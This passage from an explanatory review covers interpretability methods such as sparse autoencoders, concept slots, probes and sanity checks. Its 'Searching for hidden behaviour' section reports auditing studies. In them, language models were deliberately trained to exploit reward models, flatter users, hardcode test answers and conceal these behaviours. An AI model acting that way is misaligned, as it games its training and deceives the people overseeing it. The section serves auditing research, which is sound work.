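Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to name its neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses directly. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table gives the number that were significant on held-out texts and the AUC of all 20 together.

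| Method | Headlines, significant | Headlines, AUC | Speeches, significant | Speeches, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 10 | 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 8 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.68 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. Republicans talked more about illegal immigration, while Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy and the handling of the Iraq war.

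These are associations, and some have dull explanations. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" also predicted a Republican speaker, perhaps because Republicans held the majority and so managed more of the procedure. Upworthy's random assignment shows that one headline caused more clicks than another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of surprise, because two headlines usually differ in several ways. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step can use any statistical model, including one that controls for other variables.

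Some of the findings added to what was known about well-studied data. An earlier analysis of the speeches had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party. These phrases alone predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, which rose to 0.74 when Movva and colleagues added 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run. The hypotheses were also more informative than the phrases. The earlier list linked "oil companies" to Democrats, and the corresponding hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies. In the main comparison, three computational science researchers rated the significant hypotheses from both datasets and judged 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs helpful by majority vote.

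To test how much the SAE contributed to these results, Movva and colleagues replaced it and left the other steps unchanged. Across the headlines, the speeches and a third dataset of restaurant reviews, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant with the SAE, compared with 30 for the raw coordinates of the embeddings, 27 for the neurons of a network trained to predict the outcome, and 23 for principal components. The average predictive score hardly changed, at 0.717 with the SAE and 0.706 with the raw coordinates. But the names fitted SAE latents much better, with an average F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.64 for the best alternative. So the SAE mainly contributed features that a language model could name and that didn't repeat one another.

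### A rhyme chosen in advance

The other main example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which also learns sparse latents without labels, but is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers instead of its own input. Peng and colleagues count it as a kind of SAE in their argument.

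Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the latents that had contributed to it and found that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

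They then suppressed these latents and activated one for "green", which changed the predicted last word, but only when they made the edit at the line break. The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the whole line made sense with its new ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word, either "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time.

A linear probe could have detected the coming rhyme at the line break, but someone would first have had to suspect that it was there. After Lindsey and colleagues reported it, others could look for it with labels. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained probes on three families of open models and could read the future rhyme at the line break in all three, more clearly in larger models. When they swapped activations between runs, however, they found that only Gemma 3 27B depended on this information.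 *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in other language models that resemble those in Haiku. It is therefore still unclear how common such planning is. But this is the division of labour that Peng and colleagues have in mind, in which an unsupervised method suggests the concept and supervised methods test it.

The case was also chosen from among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

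### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor who suspects that a model has an unwanted behaviour, but doesn't know which one, is also looking for an unknown concept. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training. They then asked four teams who knew nothing about this training to investigate the model. Three teams found the hidden objective. They used SAEs and other techniques, including, according to Anthropic, analysis of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs added.

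In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of each tool separately. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and then trained it not to admit the behaviour. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

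The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the descriptions of the most active latents, leaving out tokens where the descriptions had no common theme. The tool gave little benefit on any type of model. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It had a second language model write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format.

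SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

In another case, the agent didn't use a good clue from the SAE. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A latent described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" was active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

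These results count against a strong version of Peng and colleagues' argument, because the concepts were unknown and the SAE still did worse. One difference from the headline study is that the agent had no outcome to rank the latents by. Movva and colleagues had thousands of texts labelled with clicks, and used a regression to reduce hundreds of latents to 20. The agent had a list of latents active on general prompts and had to guess which ones mattered. If a behaviour appears only in special circumstances, the relevant latents may also be inactive on such prompts. Some models gave Anthropic researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally, and no activation-based tool helped find this. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might make better use of the same clues.

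### Language models as a source of hypotheses

A language model can also suggest concepts without an SAE. HypoGeniC works this way, and it produced far fewer significant hypotheses than HypotheSAEs on headlines and speeches. On restaurant reviews, though, its 20 hypotheses together explained slightly more of the variance in ratings (77.5%, compared with 75.5% for HypotheSAEs). HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses mostly restated the rating, for example that the reviewer was disappointed with the experience. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

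Movva and colleagues allowed HypoGeniC up to 50 times the time and money that their own method used. But HypoGeniC's suggestions came from GPT-4o mini, while the stronger GPT-4o named the SAE latents, so a better language model might narrow the gap. The SAE would still be cheaper on large datasets, because HypoGeniC has a language model check its hypotheses against every training text. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, including training the SAE, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02 on less than a fifth of the data.

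The results are closer for *model diffing*, which means finding out how the answers of two models differ. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. They found, for example, that Grok 4 asked users for more details far more often than GPT-5 did. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this approach with asking a language model to describe the differences. They raised the number of SAE hypotheses from 10 to 40 to match the language model's output, and reworded them so that style wouldn't affect the scores. The language model approach was competitive with the SAE. So the advantage that Movva and colleagues measured doesn't extend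 to every task where the concept is unknown.

### Wrong names and missing latents

Automatic names can be too narrow or too broad. Movva and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles that editors had already sorted into topics. The method had to recover the five most common topics from a label showing whether each article belonged to any of them. It identified episodes of *The Simpsons* with an F1 of 0.92. Its name for roads in the north-eastern United States was too narrow (New York State routes), and its name for battles since 1800 was too broad (historical battles of any period). For a topic that covered only Atlantic storms, it suggested "hurricanes or tropical storms", which GPT-4o judged equivalent to the true topic even though its F1 was only 0.52.

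How narrow a name is depends partly on which texts the language model reads. If it read only the tenth of the Wikipedia articles on which a latent was most active, it could name the latent "articles about Napoleon" even though the latent responded to European leaders in general. The check on names in step 3 can also miss a name that is too broad, because it uses only texts on which the latent is at least weakly active. For example, if a latent for dogs were named "mentions an animal", the check would leave out texts about cats because the latent is inactive on them.

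Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing names on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but lack it, and checking whether the same name fits unrelated latents equally well. High naming scores alone are weak evidence, since features from randomised models can sometimes score as high.

In hypothesis generation, a bad name usually leads to a missed finding, because the final test checks the concept as the name describes it. If "mentions an animal" predicts clicks on new headlines, the finding holds whatever the latent responded to, provided that GPT-4o mini marks the texts correctly or that its mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. A wrong name does more harm when the aim is to explain a language model, because the claim is then about the latent itself.

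No later test can recover a concept that the dictionary lacks. Suppose high prices lower a restaurant's rating and low prices raise it by the same amount. A small SAE might have a single latent for any mention of price, which wouldn't help predict the rating, and the researcher could conclude that price doesn't matter. A larger SAE might have separate latents for high and low prices, which would reveal both effects. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues trained SAEs of two sizes and selected latents from both, which improved their predictions on validation data.

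Comparing how well the embeddings, the latents and the named concepts predict an outcome can show where information is lost. If the embeddings predict it much better than the latents do, the SAE has lost something relevant. If the latents predict it as well as the embeddings but the named concepts don't, the information was lost in naming the latents. In their work on Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues track the part of each activation that their latents fail to reproduce. This shows how much is missing from an explanation, but they can't interpret the missing part. When they find no latent for planning a word in a poem, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the dictionary has no latent for that plan.

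## Can one encoding hold both supervised and free features?

If a dictionary lacks a concept, a researcher with labels for it can add it herself. She reserves a latent for the concept, called a *concept slot*, and trains it to be active when the concept is present. The other latents, the *free latents*, learn without concept labels, as in an ordinary SAE. The reconstruction adds the two parts together:

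â = Ps + Qf + c

Here, s holds the slots, f holds the free latents, and the columns of P and Q are their respective directions. The slots give a researcher coordinates she can name in advance, and the free latents can represent things she didn't think to label. Some of the bottleneck models described earlier have a similar side channel, but most of the methods below leave the network unchanged and train only the encoding.

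### Why the two parts need separating

A slot can detect its concept perfectly and still be useless for steering. Suppose an SAE already has a free latent that equals 1 when a text mentions a dog and 0 otherwise, with direction u. The researcher adds a slot and trains it to take the same values. The free latent already contributes u to the reconstruction, so the slot's own direction can stay at zero, and turning the slot up then changes nothing. The free latent and the slot could also split u between them, with directions (1 − t)u and tu, and the reconstruction would be the same for every t.

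A *decorrelation penalty* favours giving the whole job to the slot. It takes every pair of a slot and a free latent, squares their covariance, and adds up the results:

penalty = sum over i and j of cov(sᵢ, fⱼ)²

If half of all texts mention dogs, the slot and the free latent have a covariance of 0.25, which adds 0.0625 to the penalty. If the free latent stops activating and the slot represents the direction u instead, the penalty is zero and the reconstruction is still perfect.

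However, the penalty detects only linear relationships because it uses covariance. Suppose a free latent always equals 1 on texts without dogs, and equals 0 or 2 equally often on texts with dogs. Its average is 1 in both cases, so the covariance is zero, even though its value shows whether there is a dog. Covariance also depends on the scale of the latents. If 100 free latents share the dog concept equally, each has a hundredth of the original covariance, and the total penalty falls to a hundredth of what it was. The penalty can therefore encourage feature splitting among the free latents. Using squared correlations would fix this scale problem, because they don't depend on scale.

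Concepts that really do occur together cause a different problem. In the earlier example of the activation c₁u₁ + c₂u₂, 80% of texts with a dog (c₁) were set outdoors (c₂), compared with 20% of the others. A free latent equal to c₂ would be a perfectly good outdoor feature, but its covariance with the dog slot is 0.15, so the penalty discourages it. The quantity c₂ − 0.6c₁ has no covariance with the slot. If the free latent takes that value (plus a constant to keep it from going negative), an exact reconstruction requires a different direction for the slot:

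c₁(u₁ + 0.6u₂) + (c₂ − 0.6c₁)u₂ = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂

The slot's direction is now u₁ + 0.6u₂, the same tilted direction that the difference in means gave. Whenever a yes-or-no slot is uncorrelated with every other latent, the direction that minimises the squared error is the difference in means. Separating the slot from the free latents therefore brings back the bias from unlabelled concepts. As before, the remedy is to label "outdoors" too and give it a slot.

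### AlignSAE's two stages

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, tested this design on GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model to memorise invented biographies of 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They then asked it questions such as "Where did Thomas Heath Stafford go to college?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the question. The six concepts are the kinds of fact a question can ask for, so the concept in this example is "university", not a particular university. The code has six slots and 10,000 free latents.

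The SAE first trains for 100 epochs (passes through the data) to reconstruct activations without labels. It then trains for 500 epochs using all the losses in the table.

| Loss | What it rewards | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | Rebuilding the activation | 1 |
| Sparsity | Small free latents (an L1 penalty) | 0.001 |
| Alignment | The right slot being higher than the other five | 1 |
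| Decorrelation | Free latents that don't vary with the slots | 0.01 |
| Value | Predicting the answer's first token from the slot | 0.5 |

The alignment loss applies a softmax to the six slots and takes the negative log probability of the correct one. Yang and colleagues define the decorrelation loss with correlations in their main text and with covariances in the appendix. As the dog example showed, the two versions behave differently when a concept is spread over many latents.

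The value loss trains a slot to encode more than its concept. When a question is about a university, a small network tries to predict the first token of the university's name from the strength of the university slot. A single number can't do this well. After training, the value loss was 3.41, about what it would be if the network gave the right token a probability of 3% every time. This falls far short of the "sufficiency guarantee" that Yang and colleagues claim for this part of the method.

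### Swapping one question for another

In layer 6 of the model's 12, the right slot was the highest on every test question that used familiar wording. On new wording, such as "alma mater" instead of "go to college", it was the highest 91.2% of the time. In the first layer, the slots were right on only 23.8% of test questions, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

To test whether the slots also control the model, Yang and colleagues asked about one attribute of a person and added the direction for another attribute's slot to the activation. They counted a swap as a success only if the model correctly gave the second attribute for the same person. When they asked where Stafford went to college and added the birth-date slot's direction, the model gave his date of birth.

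At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 85%. The 85% figure is better supported, because the paper's error analysis at strength 2 covers 154 failures, which matches a success rate of about 85% over 1,000 trials.

In 116 of those 154 failures, the answer was of the right kind but wrong for the person, such as another person's university. At strength 10, 636 of the 766 failures were of this type. In one, the model answered "Geography" when the person's major was Physical Therapy. A strong push seems to preserve the kind of fact being asked for but not the identity of the person.

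### What the disentanglement scores measure

The abstract also reports that AlignSAE improves disentanglement by a factor of between nine and infinity. The measure is the *mutual information gap*. For each concept, it takes the two slots that carry the most information about that concept and computes

gap = (information in the best slot − information in the second-best) / total uncertainty about the concept

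With six concepts, AlignSAE scored 0.173 and an ordinary SAE of the same size scored 0.000, and dividing by that zero gives the infinity. In an experiment with 20 concepts, described below, AlignSAE scored 0.035 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.004.

The result looks better as ratios than as scores. If six concepts were equally common and each slot were active on exactly its own concept, the gap would be 0.93, counting each concept as present or absent. AlignSAE is far below that, even though its slots identify the concept every time on familiar wording. The softmax may be the reason, since it depends only on the differences between slots. Slot values of 5 and 1 give the same probabilities as 9 and 5, so the alignment loss never requires the wrong slots to be inactive. The right slot can always have the highest value while the others vary considerably.

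### Removing one loss at a time

Yang and colleagues repeated the second stage, leaving out each of the three added losses in turn. The table shows how often the right slot was highest on new wording, and the swap success at the strength that worked best.

| Training | Right slot | Swap success | Best strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All losses | 91.2% | 84.7% | 2 |
| No alignment | 16.7% | 5.3% | 0.1 |
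| No decorrelation | 68.9% | 4.6% | 10 |
| No value loss | 17.2% | 72.0% | 100 |

Without decorrelation, the slots still detected most concepts but could hardly change an answer, as in the example where a free latent had already captured the dog direction. The last row is harder to understand, and the paper does not explain it. The alignment loss was still training the slots to identify the attribute, but they did so no better than chance. Their directions could still steer the model when the push was strong enough.

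The first stage matters more for the free latents than for the slots. When the researchers skipped it, the right slot was highest on 97.0% of held-out questions, compared with 95.4% with it. But the reconstruction error was 61% higher, and the free latents largely duplicated one another. They also report that skipping the stage raised the total loss by 80%. That figure is doubtful, because the losses they list, weighted as they state, add up to about 1.8 with or without the stage.

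### Two relations in a row

The second experiment uses 20 relations between 60 people, and the code has 100,000 free latents. A typical question is "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The model has to name Dominic, who reports to Avery, and then Gerald, who is Dominic's friend. The "reports to" slot should be highest while the model produces the first name, and the "friend of" slot while it produces the second.

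The slots were right at both steps on every question, but they gave almost no control over the answer, since at most 7.86% of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary SAE, between 1.5% and 2.7% succeeded, close to the 1.7% expected from naming one of the 60 people at random. Yang and colleagues say the rate was low because the edit changed one token's activation at one layer, while the final answer draws on all the earlier tokens through attention.

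AlignSAE also steered better than a linear probe that identified the relation nearly 100% of the time, but AxBench showed that probes are a weak baseline for steering. A well-separated slot should learn a direction close to the difference in means, so a comparison with difference in means would have shown how much the rest of the method adds.

The slots also helped track the model's training in this experiment. At epoch 10, the right slot was highest 38% of the time at the first step. By epoch 40 this had reached 100%, and the model's accuracy on new questions jumped only after the slots had become reliable.

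### Labels for what and where

G-SAE, which Härle, Friedrich and colleagues developed independently in 2025, also trains chosen latents on labelled concepts. Yang and colleagues see it as support for the basic idea, and say that its evaluation scores how well a single latent isolates a concept. Yang and colleagues' swap test is more demanding, because a latent could isolate "university" perfectly and still be unable to change the model's answer.

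Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, use more detailed supervision, on image classifiers. For each image and each concept, such as "beard", one model judges whether the concept is present and another marks the pixels it covers. The slots learn to predict both. The researchers then freeze this part and train a decoder to rebuild the activation from the concept predictions alone. Last, they train 36 free latents to supply whatever is missing:

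loss = ‖a − â(concepts) − â(free)‖² + sparsity penalty

The method has no decorrelation penalty and separates supervised from free features by the order of training. In the dog example, the result would be the same. The best reconstruction from the dog label alone moves along u₁ + 0.6u₂, so the slot captures the outdoor component first and the free latents encode what is left. The masks should help with this, because grass and sky lie outside the dog's outline.

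Evidence from faces supports this. Ding and colleagues trained only on facial concepts and compared how well the concept part of the encoding rebuilt the face and the background. In three early layers of a small classifier, the error was 1.40 to 1.47 times as large on the background as on the face. An older method, trained only on whether each concept was present, had a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02, so it rebuilt the background about as well as the face.

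The main practical test was detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Concept scores tend to be less decisive on such images, so the detector flags an image when the entropy of its scores (a measure of indecision) is high. Its AUC was between 0.87 and 0.97 on four combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 for the best alternative. However, all the altered images came from one simple attack, and they didn't have higher entropy as consistently as the paper claims. In two layers of one model, their entropy was lower than that of the originals. In the layer used for the 0.87 result, the averages were almost the same, at 0.186 for altered images and 0.185 for originals.

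Masks also restrict the method to concepts that have a location. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit abstract concepts or ones spread over the whole image. It also isn't obvious what a mask for "formal" or "sarcastic" would look like.

### Replacing weak latents

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, started with a trained SAE and added only the concepts it lacked. Their SAE has 65,536 latents and reads activations from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They rated each latent's interpretability by how closely it followed CLIP's scores for the best-fitting concept name. To rate its steerability, they showed a blank image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, increased the latent's activation, and compared LLaVA's one-word description with that name.

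Of the latents, 19% were above average on both measures and 36% were below average on both. This is partly because the cut-offs were averages. When the researchers set the steering cut-off at the average score of the encoder's original neurons, the share that did well on both rose to 29%. The finding about missing concepts doesn't depend on averages. Although the SAE was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it had no latent for 27% of the concepts on one list made for ImageNet and 45% on another.

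The researchers then deleted the latents with the lowest combined marks, kept and froze about 30,000, and added roughly 2,000 slots for concepts that the remaining latents didn't cover. The slots' encoder learned to match CLIP's scores for each concept name, so the researchers didn't need labelled images. To make the slots useful for steering, they trained the decoder so that passing each reconstruction back through that encoder gave the same scores.

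Kulkarni and colleagues report that the resulting CB-SAE improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, averaged over three models that use the activations. The table breaks down the scores for one of these models, a version of LLaVA. Here, steerability is measured with all the other latents set to zero.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
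| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Concept slots | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Finished CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the deletions. The kept latents already averaged 0.238 for interpretability and 0.263 for steerability, so adding the slots raised interpretability by 0.006 and lowered steerability by 0.002. The researchers had also used much the same measures to choose which latents to keep. The slots add coverage of concepts the user asked for, and they steer better than the average latent in the original SAE, though worse than the kept latents.

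Reconstruction got only slightly worse. When CLIP classified ImageNet photographs from reconstructed activations, its accuracy was 74.1% with the original SAE and 73.8% with CB-SAE. But the deleted latents had held information needed for reconstruction. Switching off a latent that scored low on both measures increased the reconstruction error about four times as much, on average, as switching off one that scored high on both. The new slots have to replace some of that lost information, so training rewards a slot named "rubber" for carrying information unrelated to rubber. This makes leakage more likely, and the paper doesn't measure leakage.

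A slot that steers one model well may also fail on another. For the 1,329 concepts that had slots in both the LLaVA and image-generator versions of CB-SAE, the steering scores had a correlation of only 0.06.

### Placing red

A concept's position can also be chosen before the network has learned anything. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained tiny autoencoders on colours. The encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a code of four numbers and rescales the code to length one, and the decoder turns it back into a colour. Two terms in the loss arrange the codes:

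anchor = 1 − z·v, for samples labelled "red"

separation = average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of samples

The anchor term pulls labelled reds towards a direction chosen beforehand, v = (1, 0, 0, 0). The separation term pushes apart codes that nearly coincide. A pair of codes with a cosine similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 to this term, while a pair with a similarity of 0.9 adds only 0.00003.

On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples had a "red" label, or about 0.09%. So few labels can be enough because similar colours tend to get similar codes, and moving a few reds into place therefore moves the others too. Training for the main model also used about 108 labels to pull vivid colours towards the plane of the first two coordinates, where the hues formed a colour wheel on their own. All 60 training runs produced the intended layout.

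Fraser and Wielopolski then deleted red by setting every weight into and out of the first coordinate to zero. The reconstruction error rose by 0.33 for red, about what a random colour would give, and by 0.34 for cyan. Lime, purple, black, grey and white were unaffected.

Cyan is opposite red on a colour wheel, so with red at (1, 0, 0, 0), cyan naturally falls near (−1, 0, 0, 0). The anchor term didn't prevent this because it applies only to samples labelled "red". The first coordinate therefore encoded both red and cyan, and deleting it removed both.

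A gentler edit, which subtracts a code's component along v while the model runs, raised the error for red by 0.28 and did not affect cyan. As written, the paper's formula, z − (z·v)v, would also erase a code at (−1, 0, 0, 0), so the researchers presumably applied it only to codes on red's side.

To reserve the coordinate for red, they added two repulsion terms that apply to every sample, labelled or not:

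max(0, z·v) and z₁²

If cyan is at (−1, 0, 0, 0), the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so the second term drives cyan away. Both terms also push against red, so the researchers made repulsion strong early in training to clear the space, then shifted the emphasis to the anchor. In the new model, deleting the coordinate raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan unchanged.

The repulsion terms may not explain all of the improvement, because the second model also had different hidden layers and a fifth coordinate. The extra coordinate was probably necessary. Colours vary in three ways, and so do codes of unit length with four coordinates. If one of the four were reserved for red, the codes for all the other colours could vary in only two ways, too few to tell them apart. Reserving a coordinate for one concept leaves the network less room to encode the others.

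The figures for both models also come from runs that the researchers selected from 60, partly for how selectively the edit worked. They scored selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the edit, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. Across all the runs, the average score was 0.95 for the gentler edit in the first model and 0.86 for deletion in the second, and scores varied much more between runs in the second.

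The same gap exists in codes with slots. An alignment loss puts "dog" in the dog slot but doesn't penalize the slot for also encoding "outdoors". AlignSAE's decorrelation loss mainly addresses the opposite problem, where the free latents duplicate the slot. Marconato and colleagues' leakage test would directly check for extra information in the slot, but the papers on AlignSAE, Concept-SAE and CB-SAE don't include it.

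### The balance between labels and reconstruction

When the labels and the activations disagree, the loss weights decide which one the slot follows. Suppose a text mentions a dog in passing, the network stores "dog" at strength 0.4, and the label is 1. If the slot's direction is fixed and has length one, training minimises

(0.4 − s)² + λ(1 − s)²

which is smallest at s = (0.4 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1 the slot's value is 0.45, close to what the network stores. With λ = 10 it is 0.95, close to what the annotator wrote. Both settings could give a perfect detection score, so accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two the slot is reporting.

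AlignSAE's alignment loss has no target like the 1 in this example. It keeps falling as the right slot grows, so the slot's size depends on how much the other losses limit it. This may partly explain why the best steering strength was 2 in one experiment, 50 in another and 100 in an ablation. Yang and colleagues used one set of weights throughout and didn't tune them for the results they report, which makes the results more credible but leaves open how much they depend on the weights. In early trials, though, they found that a sparsity weight above 0.01 left too many latents permanently inactive. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid explicit weights by minimising their losses in turn, each with its own optimiser. The balance between the competing losses then depends on the optimisers' settings.

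AlignSAE's tests are also easier than ordinary text. Each question asks for exactly one attribute, and the softmax relies on this because it makes the slots compete for a single winner. For a French sentence about a dog outdoors, three slots would be correct. Handling such text would require a separate yes-or-no loss for each slot, and the researchers would then have to deal with correlations between concepts, which the one-attribute questions avoid. The questions were worded from templates. When the researchers had a language model write more varied ones, many were too indirect for GPT-2 to answer, so they left them out of the main experiments.

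The largest test of AlignSAE used 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts about real people, films and places. The correct slot had the highest activation on 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of examples with unfamiliar wording or people. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Yang and colleagues don't report any swaps for this test, so it shows that the slots can identify more concepts, but not that they can control them. Steerling-8B has far more concepts, but its developers built them into the model from the start.

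Anchoring needs even more work. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that concepts in language may need a larger share of labelled examples than red did, and that the attraction and repulsion terms of many anchored concepts could work against one another. Transformers also have residual connections, which carry information around each layer, so a concept that the loss confines to one place could still reach the output by another route.

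## Does a feature show what the model computes?

A feature can track a concept perfectly even if the model doesn't use that feature. A supervised method may find a concept mainly because a researcher trained it to. An SAE may produce easily named latents that play no part in the model's computation. Researchers test for these problems by applying the same method to cases with no learned structure to find, and by editing a feature to see whether the model's output changes.

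### Control tasks for probes

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activation for that word. The activation may contain grammatical information, or it may contain only the word's identity, in which case the probe has memorised which words are nouns and which are verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise a tag for each word. Their *control task* randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real tags. If "walk" gets "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

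The table gives results for ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network can learn nearly any list of tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

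*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike natural language, because they give each word only one tag, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether high accuracy on random tags can come only from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, and finds this more stable than accuracy when the probe's settings change. Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*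 (2025).

Concept slots raise the same doubt. Yang and colleagues concede that AlignSAE has one slot per concept because of its training objective, and that GPT-2 may not organise the information that way. But they also propose using a relation's slot to check whether the model is using that relation. An active slot doesn't show this, because GPT-2 computes its answer without reading the slots. The researchers could easily add a control task by assigning the 1,000 people in their data to six random groups, training six slots to detect the groups, and testing them on new wordings. GPT-2 never learned these groups, so the result would show how much of the slots' accuracy could come from their own training.

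### Randomising the model

The corresponding control for an SAE is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

- the model as it was before training;
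- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

To score a latent, a language model first wrote a description of it. The language model then read texts with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the latent was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random models and close to chance for the noise version. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for the trained and random models. The scores of the trained and random models differed more when the models were smaller.

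What distinguished the trained models was the range of tokens that activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is one token's share of the latent's total activation in the texts that activate it most. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. For example, one latent deep inside a random model responded to the word "tasks" and another to "small". Such latents are easy to describe, but they may reflect only which word is in the text.

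The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. High entropy alone isn't a sign of an abstract concept, since the noise version had high entropy too.

A random network can yield describable latents because it gives each token a consistent vector, and its layers may preserve the differences between these vectors. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks could also make their inputs look sparser, but the researchers don't settle which effect explains the main result. In their view, SAEs may still learn something from trained models, but average description scores can't show that they do. They cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

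### Randomising the dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. With a *frozen decoder*, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. With a *frozen encoder*, the directions used to detect latents stayed random while the decoder and the activation thresholds learned. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

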